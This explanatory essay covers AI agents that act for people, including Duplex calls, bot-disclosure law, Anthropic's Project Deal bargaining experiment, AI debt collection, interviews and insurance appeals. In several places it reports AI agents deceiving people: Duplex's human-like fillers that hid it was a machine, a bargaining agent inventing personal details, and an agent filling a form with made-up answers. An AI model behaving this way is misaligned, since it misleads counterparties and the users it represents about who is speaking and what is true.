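Customers can't hold a company to everything its chatbot says. In 2023, a man persuaded a Californian Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell him a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. He could hardly have claimed to believe that the dealer had approved that price. An invented restriction doesn't bind customers either, so Sam's email couldn't impose a one-device rule on people who had subscribed without one. But someone who bought a second subscription because of the email would have had a claim much like Moffatt's.

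### When the customer's agent gets it wrong

Consumers' agents can also give companies false information. For example, the furniture seller might ask her agent to insure her home. The application has a question about claims in the past five years. She claimed for a burst pipe three years ago, but the agent doesn't have that information, so it answers "none", much as Comet made up data on a public administration form.

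Blaming her agent would probably help her no more than blaming the chatbot helped Air Canada. She would have a better defence if the insurer sued her for damages, because negligence requires carelessness, and she knows little about how her agent works, whereas Air Canada could test and correct its chatbot. Rivers also based the airline's duty of care on its being a business serving a consumer, and a consumer may not owe a business the same duty.

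But the insurer may not need to sue. Under general American contract law, a party can usually cancel a contract it entered because of an important false statement, even an innocent one, though the rules for insurance vary by state. Britain's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 gives careless customers more protection. If she was careless and paid £600 for a policy that would have cost £800 with the true answer, the insurer can reduce any claim by a quarter, paying £7,500 on a £10,000 loss. If she took reasonable care, it must pay in full. A court might well decide that letting an agent submit the form unread was not reasonable care.

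Moffatt discovered the chatbot's mistake within months, but the seller might not learn of her agent's mistake until her house floods, when it is too late to correct the form. If an agent doesn't have the answer to a question, it should therefore leave it blank or ask her, even if the application takes another day.

### The voice on the phone

Duplex raised a different problem, because its calls could be accurate about the booking and still mislead the person who answered into thinking the caller was human. Google announced it in May 2018 as a system that would phone businesses to book tables and haircuts or ask about opening hours. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018) explains that the system used sounds such as "hmm" and "uh", partly to cover pauses while the software was working. In Google's user studies, these sounds made the conversations seem more natural.

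Google played recordings of such calls to a cheering audience at its developer conference. The people who answered apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. Fortune (2018) quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called it "horrifying" that Google had added the hesitations to deceive them. Google replied that the recordings came from an early demonstration and that it was designing the feature "with disclosure built-in".

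By late June, Duplex still said "um", but it introduced itself as automated and said it was recording the call. *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) describes a demonstration in which a reporter playing a restaurant employee objected to the recording. Duplex said Google would call back on an unrecorded line, and a human operator did so within minutes. Scientific American reported that Duplex mentioned recording only in states where the law required it.

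Google didn't apply its new policy consistently. *Google duplex robot calls restaurants businesses transparency*, a November 2018 article, describes a real call in which Duplex mentioned Google but never said it was a machine. The table compares the opening words of four calls.

| Opening words | Says it is a machine? | Says whom it acts for? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm calling to book a women's haircut for a client" (May 2018) | No | An unnamed client |
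| "I'm Google's automated booking service, so I'll record the call" (June 2018) | Yes | Google only |
| "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client" (June 2018) | Yes, in the next sentence | An unnamed client |
| "I'm calling from Google, so the call may be recorded" (November 2018) | No | An unnamed client, in the previous sentence |

Google still makes such calls. In November 2025 it began offering to phone nearby shops to ask about stock and prices, using Duplex with a newer Gemini model (Srinivasan, 2025, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). Google says each call begins by announcing that an automated system is calling on behalf of a user, according to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* Google lets businesses opt out in their settings or by telling the caller to stop.

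### What the other side may want to know

A restaurant employee may want to know that a caller is a machine so that she can speak more simply, ask for a person or refuse to be recorded. She may also want to know whom it acts for, in case the diner is a regular customer or doesn't turn up. She may need to know what the agent has the authority to accept, such as a $50 deposit or a table at 8:30 when the diner asked for 7:00.

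None of the four openings in the table mentions the agent's authority. This hardly matters for an ordinary reservation, since the restaurant takes a name and risks little. It matters much more when an agent negotiates a $2,000 removal job that its user might later disown.

Riedl and Desai's "disclosure problem" is mainly about whom the agent acts for. Computer scientists usually model an agent and its principal, the person who sets its goal, and leave out the third party the agent deals with. The law of agency gives human agents incentives that don't work on software. It gives them reasons to tell the third party whom they work for. It can also make them liable if they exceed their authority and the third party loses money as a result, so they have a reason to be accurate about what the principal has permitted.

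Riedl and Desai expect online payment systems to solve much of this, because a bank backs the purchase when a shop receives a valid card number. These systems don't cover negotiations and promises made before payment. Their example is bots that reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. If the buyer never appears, the restaurant has an empty table and nobody to charge.

They propose training agents to treat disclosure as part of honesty, and suggest that courts might hold developers liable for hiding an agent's existence or whom it acts for. Training would help, but even when an agent identifies itself honestly, the restaurant has only the agent's own statement to rely on.

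### What California and the European Union require

California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot online to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity. The prohibition applies only if the person using the bot also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under that section.

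Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025), an analysis of a bill to widen the law, confirms that it applies to individuals as well as companies. But a user whose agent poses as human while truthfully describing a wardrobe doesn't break it. A user whose agent invents a rival buyer without the user's knowledge probably doesn't either, because the law requires a knowing deception. The law also defines a bot as an account whose activity is entirely or almost entirely automated, so an agent that answers a few messages from its user's ordinary Facebook account, as Muse did for Robb, probably doesn't count. Phone calls such as Duplex's are probably exempt too, because the law covers only communications on websites and apps.

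California's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed several of these gaps. It would have required bots that could pass for human, whatever their purpose, to disclose at first contact that they were bots and to answer truthfully when asked. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025.

A narrower bill became law on September 28, 2026. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present a customer-service chatbot as human, and must disclose that it is a machine if a reasonable customer would probably be misled. Only public prosecutors can enforce the rule, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law doesn't cover customers' agents, and it would not have covered Cursor's maker in April 2025, when the company's annual revenue was about $100 million.

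Article 50 of the EU AI Act places the main duty on the company that develops an AI system. If the company intends the system to interact directly with people, it must design the system to tell them, by the start of the interaction, that they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay parts of the Act would not postpone this duty. Under Article 50, it would give extra time only for marking AI-generated content, and only to systems already on the market.

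The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. But the disclosure duty falls on the developer, so it should still cover an agent that phones a restaurant for a private diner. It is less clear whether the duty covers a general assistant that writes emails from its user's account, since the developer might say it intended the assistant to interact only with the user. Neither Article 50 nor California's bot law requires an agent to say whom it acts for or what it may agree to.

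### Proving whom an agent acts for

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) calls for agents to identify themselves and their principals to the websites they use. It cites existing technology that could support this, including OAuth, which lets a user give an app limited access to an account without sharing the password, and verifiable credentials like those Stanford HAI proposes.

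The furniture seller's bank, which has already checked her identity, might sign a credential stating that a particular agent acts for her and may spend up to $150 on a van before Friday. The agent would show this to the van firm, whose software would check the bank's signature. The agent would also sign a fresh message with its own secret key to prove that it didn't copy someone else's credential. If the agent offered $220, the firm would know that the offer exceeded the agent's authority and couldn't later claim to have believed otherwise.

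But the firm also learns that she is willing to pay $150, when it might otherwise have charged $110. It would be better for the bank to keep the limit secret and confirm only whether an agreed price falls within it. The bank would have to allow very few checks per booking, or the firm could find the limit by trying $120, then $130, and so on.

Users may also have good reasons to withhold their names. Pattison and colleagues suggest that where a person could use a website anonymously, an agent should be able to prove that somebody has authorised it without saying who. This would work for checking a shop's stock, but a restaurant worried about no-shows would still want a name, or perhaps a deposit, which would protect it better.

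A credential also doesn't prove that an agent's statements are true. It would show the insurer that the application came from the seller's agent, but the insurer still wouldn't know whether the seller had in fact made no claims.

### Whether honesty costs the user

The main objection to disclosure is that people treat machines worse. Google had some evidence of this with Duplex. Nakashima reports that people hung up on an early, stilted version, and that Duplex's success rate rose as its voice became more natural. In June 2018, a Google executive said that some businesses were still hanging up.

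Xueming Luo and colleagues tested how disclosing a chatbot affects sales in a field experiment published in *Marketing Science* in 2019. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as experienced staff when it didn't say it was a machine, but disclosing this at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic.

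Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found a similar drawback to disclosure in a 2019 experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both do better if they cooperate. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, as long as people thought the bots were human. The advantage disappeared when the researchers told people they were playing with a bot.

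These results give companies a motive to hide that a caller is a machine, but they don't show that hiding it is justified. If four in five buyers change their minds when they learn this, the information evidently matters to them. The effect of disclosure may be smaller when the caller is a consumer's agent, since a restaurant that hangs up loses a booking. Public attitudes to AI have also probably changed a lot since 2019.

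Websites are a more serious obstacle. Pattison and colleagues describe platforms that block agents or quietly give them worse service, often without distinguishing an agent sent by a paying customer from a program that copies the whole site. Developers respond by disguising their agents as ordinary users. An agent that identifies itself may therefore be easier to block than one that doesn't. Pattison and colleagues want to pair the duty to disclose with limits on blocking. Platforms would have to disclose how they treat agents, and could restrict them only to prevent concrete harms such as fraud or overloaded servers.

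American disability law offers a precedent for this approach. Deaf people have long phoned businesses through relay services, in which an operator reads out what the caller types, and some businesses have hung up on them. Federal rules now require businesses open to the public to answer relay calls as they would any others. Leviathan and Matias suggested in 2018 that Duplex could help people with hearing impairments make calls. A similar rule could protect them if they use an agent. But a restaurant has good reason to turn away a bot that resells its tables. If agents don't say whom they act for, its staff can't tell a deaf diner's agent from a reseller's and may hang up on both.

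## Project Deal: bargaining through agents of unequal quality

A user can lose money because the other side has a better agent, even if neither agent says anything false. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this disadvantage in a market where every trader was an AI agent. At the company's San Francisco office in December 2025, 69 employees let versions of Claude buy and sell their belongings.

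### One set of goods in four markets

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers became the agent's instructions. Each employee had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent.

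The market ran for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave the agents turns at random to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. The employees couldn't approve or stop anything. Anthropic says it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.

Project Deal ran four markets with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. Employees didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real until they had answered a survey about the results of all four. The real one was an all-Opus market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

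Random assignment makes this a good test of the models, because employees with desirable goods were as likely to get Haiku as anyone else.

### What the better model was worth

In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. That is a large difference, since the 186 deals averaged only 5.4 per person, counting both buyers and sellers. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. At those differences, someone who sold three items and bought three would have ended up about $15 worse off with Haiku than with Opus.

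A ten-year-old folding bicycle that needed repairs sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer, Rowan. Anthropic published part of the first negotiation, in which Opus also represented Rowan. Rowan's agent announced at the start that it could spend up to $100. The seller's agent suggested $75, Rowan's offered $55 because of the bike's condition, and they settled on $65.

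Haiku therefore cost the seller $27, about ten times the average difference. It doesn't seem to have broken any rule, since the employees had given minimum prices in their interviews and $38 was presumably above the seller's. Checking the sale against a spending limit, an approval record or a signed mandate would reveal nothing wrong. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the $27 is a residual loss, a loss that remains after the principal has taken precautions.

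Opening prices may explain much of the gap. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby for $60, and competing buyers pushed it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and took $35. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that opening offers also strongly influenced the final deal in simulated bargaining. Agents that were told what the other side valued understood it but rarely used it to get a better deal.

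The average prices are less reliable than the comparisons between identical items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, which suggests that buyers paid much more when Haiku represented them. But Haiku sellers got $18.84 from Opus buyers, slightly more than Opus sellers did, presumably because the goods were different. Anthropic acknowledges that even the figures of $2.68 and $2.45 may be somewhat too high if Opus was better at finding promising deals.

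### Whether the losers noticed

In the survey, employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Employees also ranked the four sets of goods they would have bought and sold. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus result higher and 11 ranked their Haiku result higher.

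The ranking is weak evidence that people couldn't tell the difference. With only 28 people, at least 20 had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, so a split of 17 to 11 is compatible with either a moderate preference or none. Some people may also have noticed the prices and not cared. For example, someone who got a book they wanted through Haiku could reasonably prefer that to saving $2.45.

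The fairness scores are more worrying. Fowler knew at once that $31 was too much for a dozen eggs, because most people know roughly what eggs cost. A broken bicycle has no usual price, so $38 looks fair to a seller who doesn't know that another agent could get $65. The employees saw the results of all four markets, but an ordinary user would see only one price.

The experiment has other limits. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading with colleagues, and one told his agent that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". The sums were small, and both models came from Anthropic, which charges more for the one that got better deals. Strangers bargaining over a car might see a larger gap between the models, or might watch their agents more closely.

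### Telling an agent to drive a hard bargain

Anthropic found no evidence that tougher instructions could make up for a weak agent. One employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the instruction made no statistically significant difference. It didn't help buyers pay less, either.

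The agents could follow instructions about style, as Rowan's cowboy agent shows. But employees chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel from September, tested the effect of instructions more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books. Anthropic then reran every trading session dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. Telling agents to be tough helped a little this time, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

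Instructions about things other than tone can strongly affect the outcome. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations over supply contracts and told the agents how costly delay would be for each side. These figures accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how buyer and seller divided the gains. But the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so an ordinary user would struggle to guess it.

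### What a short interview leaves out

One of the Project Deal agents bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had guessed his taste correctly, and the purchase counted as a completed deal, so two extra deals may not mean two extra benefits.

Another agent invented personal details while arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog. It explained a slow reply by saying that it had been busy moving into a new place and now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. As with the invented claims in the grocery negotiations, nobody had asked the agent to lie, but here the lie did no harm and the day with the dog went ahead.

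Project Swap measured how much an agent learns from such an interview. Participants ranked ten books, and after a five-minute chat their agents ordered 61% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but it blames the market's shortcomings mostly on what the agents didn't know about their users. If that holds elsewhere, another ten minutes of questions might help a user more than a better model would.

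Some of the book-trading agents knowingly accepted books that their users had ranked lower, so that everyone would get a book. Most people would probably approve of this at an office book swap, but not in a salary negotiation. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers serve a client while also seeking a fair outcome. The company has also considered having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It could at least record whether the user wants the agent to be generous.

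### Whether the gap persists between other models

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had earlier made nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew the wholesale price, and the buyer's agent had a budget. With DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model, they compared deals between two copies of it with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers with weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker models received 7% to 14% less.

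Those percentages refer to the sale price, so the effect on profit can be much larger. Suppose a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000. If a weak agent sells it for 14% less, the dealer's profit falls from $4,000 to $1,200.

Weak models also made plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a personal computer, agreed to prices above the buyer's budget in almost 12% of cases. Some buyers' agents told the seller their budget, although their instructions said not to reveal it unless necessary, and then accepted a price above the retail price. Rowan's agent took the same risk when it advertised that it had $100.

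Most of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones still differ. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated online business for a year and bargain with suppliers. It scored each model by the share of the bargaining range it kept, and a model that accepted the first quote would keep 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the most, at 81%, and Kimi K2.6 the least, at 60%. On an order with a $40 range, that difference would be worth about $8.60.

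A more capable model may not always get a better deal. Liang and Xu found that it did when both models came from the same company. For example, a buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller when it switched from GPT-5.2 to the smaller GPT-5-mini. But capability predicted results poorly when the models came from different companies. Alibaba's best Qwen model was highly capable, yet it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

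This qualifies Project Deal's findings, which compared only Claude models. A person who buys the agent with the best general test scores may still get one that sells poorly. The least capable models in Liang and Xu's study made a more basic mistake. They accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the best models never did. A simple profit check could catch those contracts, but it would not have caught the $38 bicycle sale.

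A user's outcome depends on how well the agent finds a counterparty as well as how well it haggles. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or building contractors and dealt with those businesses' agents. Some models came close to the best possible result for customers when the researchers gave them the three best matches, but they did worse when they had to search for themselves.

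When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' benefit fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by only 4% with the older GPT-4o. All the models also tended to accept the first proposal they received, so a fast reply had 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A good restaurant could therefore lose customers because its agent was slow, and those customers might never learn that a better meal was available.

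### From stronger agents to greater inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, argue that agents could widen existing inequalities because some people will have no agent, some will have a worse one, and some will have fewer. A person with 50 agents, for example, can ask 50 firms for a quote at once. Companies tend to charge more for better models and heavier use, so wealthier users are likely to have better agents and more of them. Sharp and colleagues also think widely available agents could reduce inequality by doing work that people once had to pay an expert for.

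Project Deal assigned models at random, so wealth played no part in who got Opus. It also had no market in which the employees bargained for themselves, so it doesn't show that Haiku's users did worse than they would have done without an agent.

The answer depends heavily on how people bargain today. In an invented example, two people buy the same chair from a shop. One can afford a premium agent and the other uses a free one.

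| Situation | Premium user pays | Free user pays | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, and only the richer person haggles | $80 | $100 | $20 |
| No agents, and neither haggles | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Both use agents | $78 | $85 | $7 |
| Both use agents, and the shop raises its list price to $120 | $94 | $102 | $8 |

If the richer person already haggles, agents narrow the gap from $20 to $7. If neither person haggles, agents create a gap, but both people pay less than before. The free user pays more than the old list price only in the last row. That could well happen if most customers start sending agents, since shops would have an obvious reason to raise list prices to leave room for a discount.

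Cheap agents may help most with tasks that people now give up on. Page (2026), in *Will AI stop us getting ripped off?*, describes Theo Miller, a writer who subscribed to the New York Times online but had to phone to cancel. He kept paying until a thief stole his credit card and he had to replace it. An agent could make that call without being a brilliant negotiator. Pattison and colleagues similarly expect agents to reduce online platforms' power over their users, and they doubt that inequality between agents is necessarily worse than existing kinds of inequality.

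Some experimental evidence supports this optimism. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, as with car repairs. In earlier experiments with people, sellers often earned more than consumers. When AI agents took both roles, prices were generally much lower and consumers almost always earned more than sellers. But the sellers' honesty depended heavily on the goal the researchers gave them, which a real garage would choose for its own agent. Depending on that goal, particular kinds of fraud either nearly disappeared or became almost universal.

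*PieArena* (2026) found that several leading models were competitive with trained human negotiators. Most people have no such training, so a good agent would probably improve their position if they can afford one. *PieArena* also found that weaker models improved a great deal when the researchers added software to organise their work, so cheap agents may be able to become better negotiators too.

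Wealth can even be a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers' agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price within budget, and got smaller discounts on the same goods than agents with small budgets. A wealthy user can easily avoid this by naming a lower budget, but only if she knows about this tendency.

Differences in agent quality may matter more between consumers and companies than among consumers. Zhu and colleagues worry about people who bargain through a small model on their phone against a merchant with a large one. A merchant can also test its agent on thousands of customers and keep whatever works, while each customer sees only a few deals. Small businesses face the same disadvantage against large companies. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses AI agents to negotiate contracts with thousands of suppliers.

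### Making the loss visible

Pattison and colleagues mention two remedies that others have proposed. Everyone could be offered a basic agent, or agents could carry credentials showing how capable they are, so that a user's agent can deal only with its equals. But Liang and Xu's results suggest that equally capable agents may still divide the gains very unevenly. And a shopper whose agent refused to deal with stronger ones might have few shops to buy from.

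Under either remedy, the bicycle's seller would still not learn that she had lost $27. Anthropic could see the loss only because it had sold the same bicycle in more than one market. A marketplace could repeat a sample of its negotiations with other models and tell users what those models would have got. It could also show recent prices for comparable goods before an agent closes a deal, though this would work better for standard goods such as phones than for items such as a broken bicycle. AI companies might be willing to run the model comparisons, but it would be better for someone else to do it, since the results would advertise the companies' most expensive models.

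## AI debt collectors and job interviewers: facing another party's agent without one

Everyone in Project Deal had an agent, but people often have to face a company's agent without one of their own. A borrower may get a call from an AI debt collector, or a job applicant may have an interview with an AI.

The company's agent has several advantages. It can draw on the borrower's payment history and on what worked in millions of earlier calls, while she knows only her own case. It can adjust its arguments to her replies, it never gets tired, and each call costs the company very little. As a hypothetical example, suppose a human call costs $2 and an automated one costs five cents. For the full value of a $40 debt, a lender could make 20 human calls or 800 automated ones.

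This suggests that people without an agent should do badly, but two large field experiments had mixed results.

### Debt collection in China

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that charged most of its roughly 10 million active users 24% interest a year. The lender used people and AI callers to chase late payments. The AI callers followed a script, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and spoke in an obviously synthetic voice.

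The lender's rules for assigning debts allowed two comparisons. AI callers kept nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and just below that line were otherwise very similar. The lender also ran a randomised test on larger debts whose borrowers had fallen behind for the second time. People handled half of these debts from the start, while AI callers handled the rest through the fifth day before people took over.

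The table shows how much less the AI groups repaid than the comparison groups, in percentage points of the overdue amount. The figures give slightly less weight to money repaid later.

| Days after the payment was due | Small debts that stayed with AI callers | Larger debts that started with AI callers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 30 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 5 | 0.7 |

In the randomised test, the gap peaked at 12 points on the fifth day, just before people took over from the AI callers. The early gap for small debts is probably an underestimate, because AI callers also handled most debts just above the cutoff for the first few days.

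Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI caller that they would pay than a human one. Those who promised a person were also 20 points more likely to have paid by the end of the day than those who promised a machine. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. Human callers also called more often at first and had longer conversations, but the difference in the number of calls explained only part of the gap.

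Borrowers who got calls from an AI for the first four days had still repaid slightly less after almost a year of calls from people than borrowers whom people had called from the start. They were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments. Borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced employee soon caught up with the rest. But even inexperienced employees collected much more than the AI did, so a person who was as bad at the job as the AI might do the same lasting damage.

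These borrowers could evidently resist the AI, but it isn't clear that resisting helped them. Late fees and interest kept adding up, and after 90 days the lender reported them to credit agencies. Someone who could afford to pay may have been better off with a persuasive caller. Human callers could also be harsher. After the fifth day, they phoned borrowers' parents and colleagues much more often than the AI did.

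Human callers eased off after the first month, but the AI kept making almost two calls a day for a year to people who hadn't paid. This persistence helped the lender by slowly making up some of the AI's earlier shortfall against the human callers, but it also meant that someone could get several hundred calls about a $42 debt.

The calls date from 2021 to 2023. Current voice agents are much less limited, but it is unclear whether they would collect more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that language models conceded more than human negotiators did in tests of debt negotiation, which would favour the borrower. But the researchers also proposed a system to correct this, and a lender would have good reason to use one.

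### Job interviews in the Philippines

For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that had received 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in hiring, reports that 67,056 of these were eligible for the experiment. The company randomly assigned 53,660 to a human or an AI interviewer and let the rest choose.

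The AI interviewer, Anna, said at the start that it was an AI. It used the same interview guide as the human recruiters, who made every hiring decision.

Of the applicants Anna interviewed, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, although recruiters had predicted that Anna would do worse. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. A 2026 version of Jabarian and Henkel's paper adds that the people hired from the AI group were no less productive.

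Anna, the AI interviewer, covered slightly more of the required topics than human interviewers did, which may have given ordinary applicants a better chance to show what they could do. Recruiters gave the applicants Anna interviewed fewer low scores and more medium ones, but no more high ones. Applicants rated AI and human interviews similarly overall, though Anna seemed less natural. The share of applicants reporting gender discrimination fell from 5.98% with human interviewers to 3.30% with Anna.

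When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason. But 5% of applicants ended an AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and technical problems affected 7%.

The applicants did well partly because their interests overlapped with the company's. The company wanted to know who was suitable, and most applicants wanted to show that they were. An AI agent negotiating their pay for the company would have had a reason to work against them. Applicants also asked Anna fewer questions than they asked human interviewers. This may have helped them get offers, since recruiters made fewer offers to people who asked many questions, but it may also have left them knowing less about the job.

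If every applicant had an AI interview, they could not all gain in the same way unless the company had more jobs to fill. Recruiters judged each person against a fixed standard, but could raise it if too many people passed. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG. The company had no role in the analysis.

### Bargaining with GPT-5

The two sides' interests conflict more directly when they bargain over a price. In *PieArena*, students at an American business school negotiated with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. In one exercise, they tried to sell it a property. The researchers measured how the two sides divided the pie, the difference between the lowest price the seller should accept and the highest the buyer should pay.

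Across 68 sessions, the students got 39.7% of the pie on average and GPT-5 got 60.3%. If the pie were worth $10,000, the average student would get $1,030 less than an even split. However, the students always played the seller, and no pairs of students did the same exercise for comparison. The seller's position may have been weaker whoever the buyer was.

The second exercise was negotiating a job offer with several terms. The students got a 53.8% share on average across 40 sessions, which wasn't statistically different from an even split. They had just been coached on this kind of negotiation, in which each side can concede the terms it cares about least. A trained person can therefore do about as well as a strong model, at least in that setting, but few people who negotiate with a company's agent have had such training.

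Persuasion may work even when people don't realise that someone is trying to persuade them. The persuasive chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment nearly tripled how often people chose sponsored books, but only 22% of the people it tried to persuade said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and again offered a dollar in place of the book, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

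The chatbot had a much stronger effect than one would expect from the Chinese debt calls. But it was compared with a search page, while the AI callers were compared with experienced people. It is also easier to persuade someone to choose a different free book than to pay a bill.

### When the insurer says no

A patient usually can't switch insurers in the middle of treatment, whereas a borrower can hang up on a debt collector and a job applicant can try another company. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied about 85 million in-network claims, or 19% of the total, under plans that Americans buy for themselves through HealthCare.gov. Patients appealed about three in every 1,000 of those denials, and the insurers upheld 66% of the denials that were appealed.

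These figures don't show how many denials came from software. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave concerned medical necessity, the kind of judgment people worry most about leaving to an algorithm. A quarter were administrative, such as missing information, and 36% were listed as "other". Not every denial is final, since a doctor may submit a new claim and get paid.

The evidence on automation comes mostly from individual cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors used a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software, not AI.

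A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth the same year alleges that patients who appealed denials linked to one of its algorithms won 90% of the time. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. The 90% figure isn't an error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, is testing AI to decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Officials say advance approval can reduce fraud and costs, but Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous". Patients can find it hard to learn who is behind such a system. In *New Report*, written for a group critical of insurers, Madley and Wolf (2026) say that documents from a freedom-of-information request show Palantir's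 role in the consortium running the Arizona trial.

### Whether AI can help patients appeal

Several organisations now offer AI tools that write letters appealing insurance denials. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* describes Claimable, which charges $50 per case and covers 28 conditions and 90 treatments. Counterforce Health, a nonprofit, offers a similar service for free. Its founder started it after his family faced a series of denials, according to the HealthWell Foundation (2026). Triage Cancer's *Triage Health Appeals Navigator* uses the same technology to help patients write letters suited to their insurance plan and stage of appeal.

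Saving time could matter a lot for smaller claims. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay $240 and an appeal has a one-in-three chance of success, so it is worth $80 on average. If appealing takes the patient five hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, she loses $20 on average. A free tool that cuts the work to one hour leaves her $60 ahead. A $50 tool that saves as much time leaves her only $10 ahead.

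Claimable says that about three in four of its users get their denials reversed, compared with one-third in KFF's figures. The difference may not all be due to the tool, because Claimable covers a limited set of treatments, perhaps the ones for which appeals work best, and its customers thought their cases were worth a $50 fee. Only a trial that randomly gave some patients the tool could show how much it helps.

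The number of people who need this help is also uncertain. *AI Denials & AI Appeals* (Unell, 2026) cites a survey of more than 4,500 privately insured adults, in which 21% said that they or a relative had had a denial in the past year. About half of those said they had appealed. KFF's figure of three in 1,000 is much lower, but it counts claims rather than people. Many of the 85 million denials were probably small administrative matters that patients never noticed, while people remember a denial that delayed an operation.

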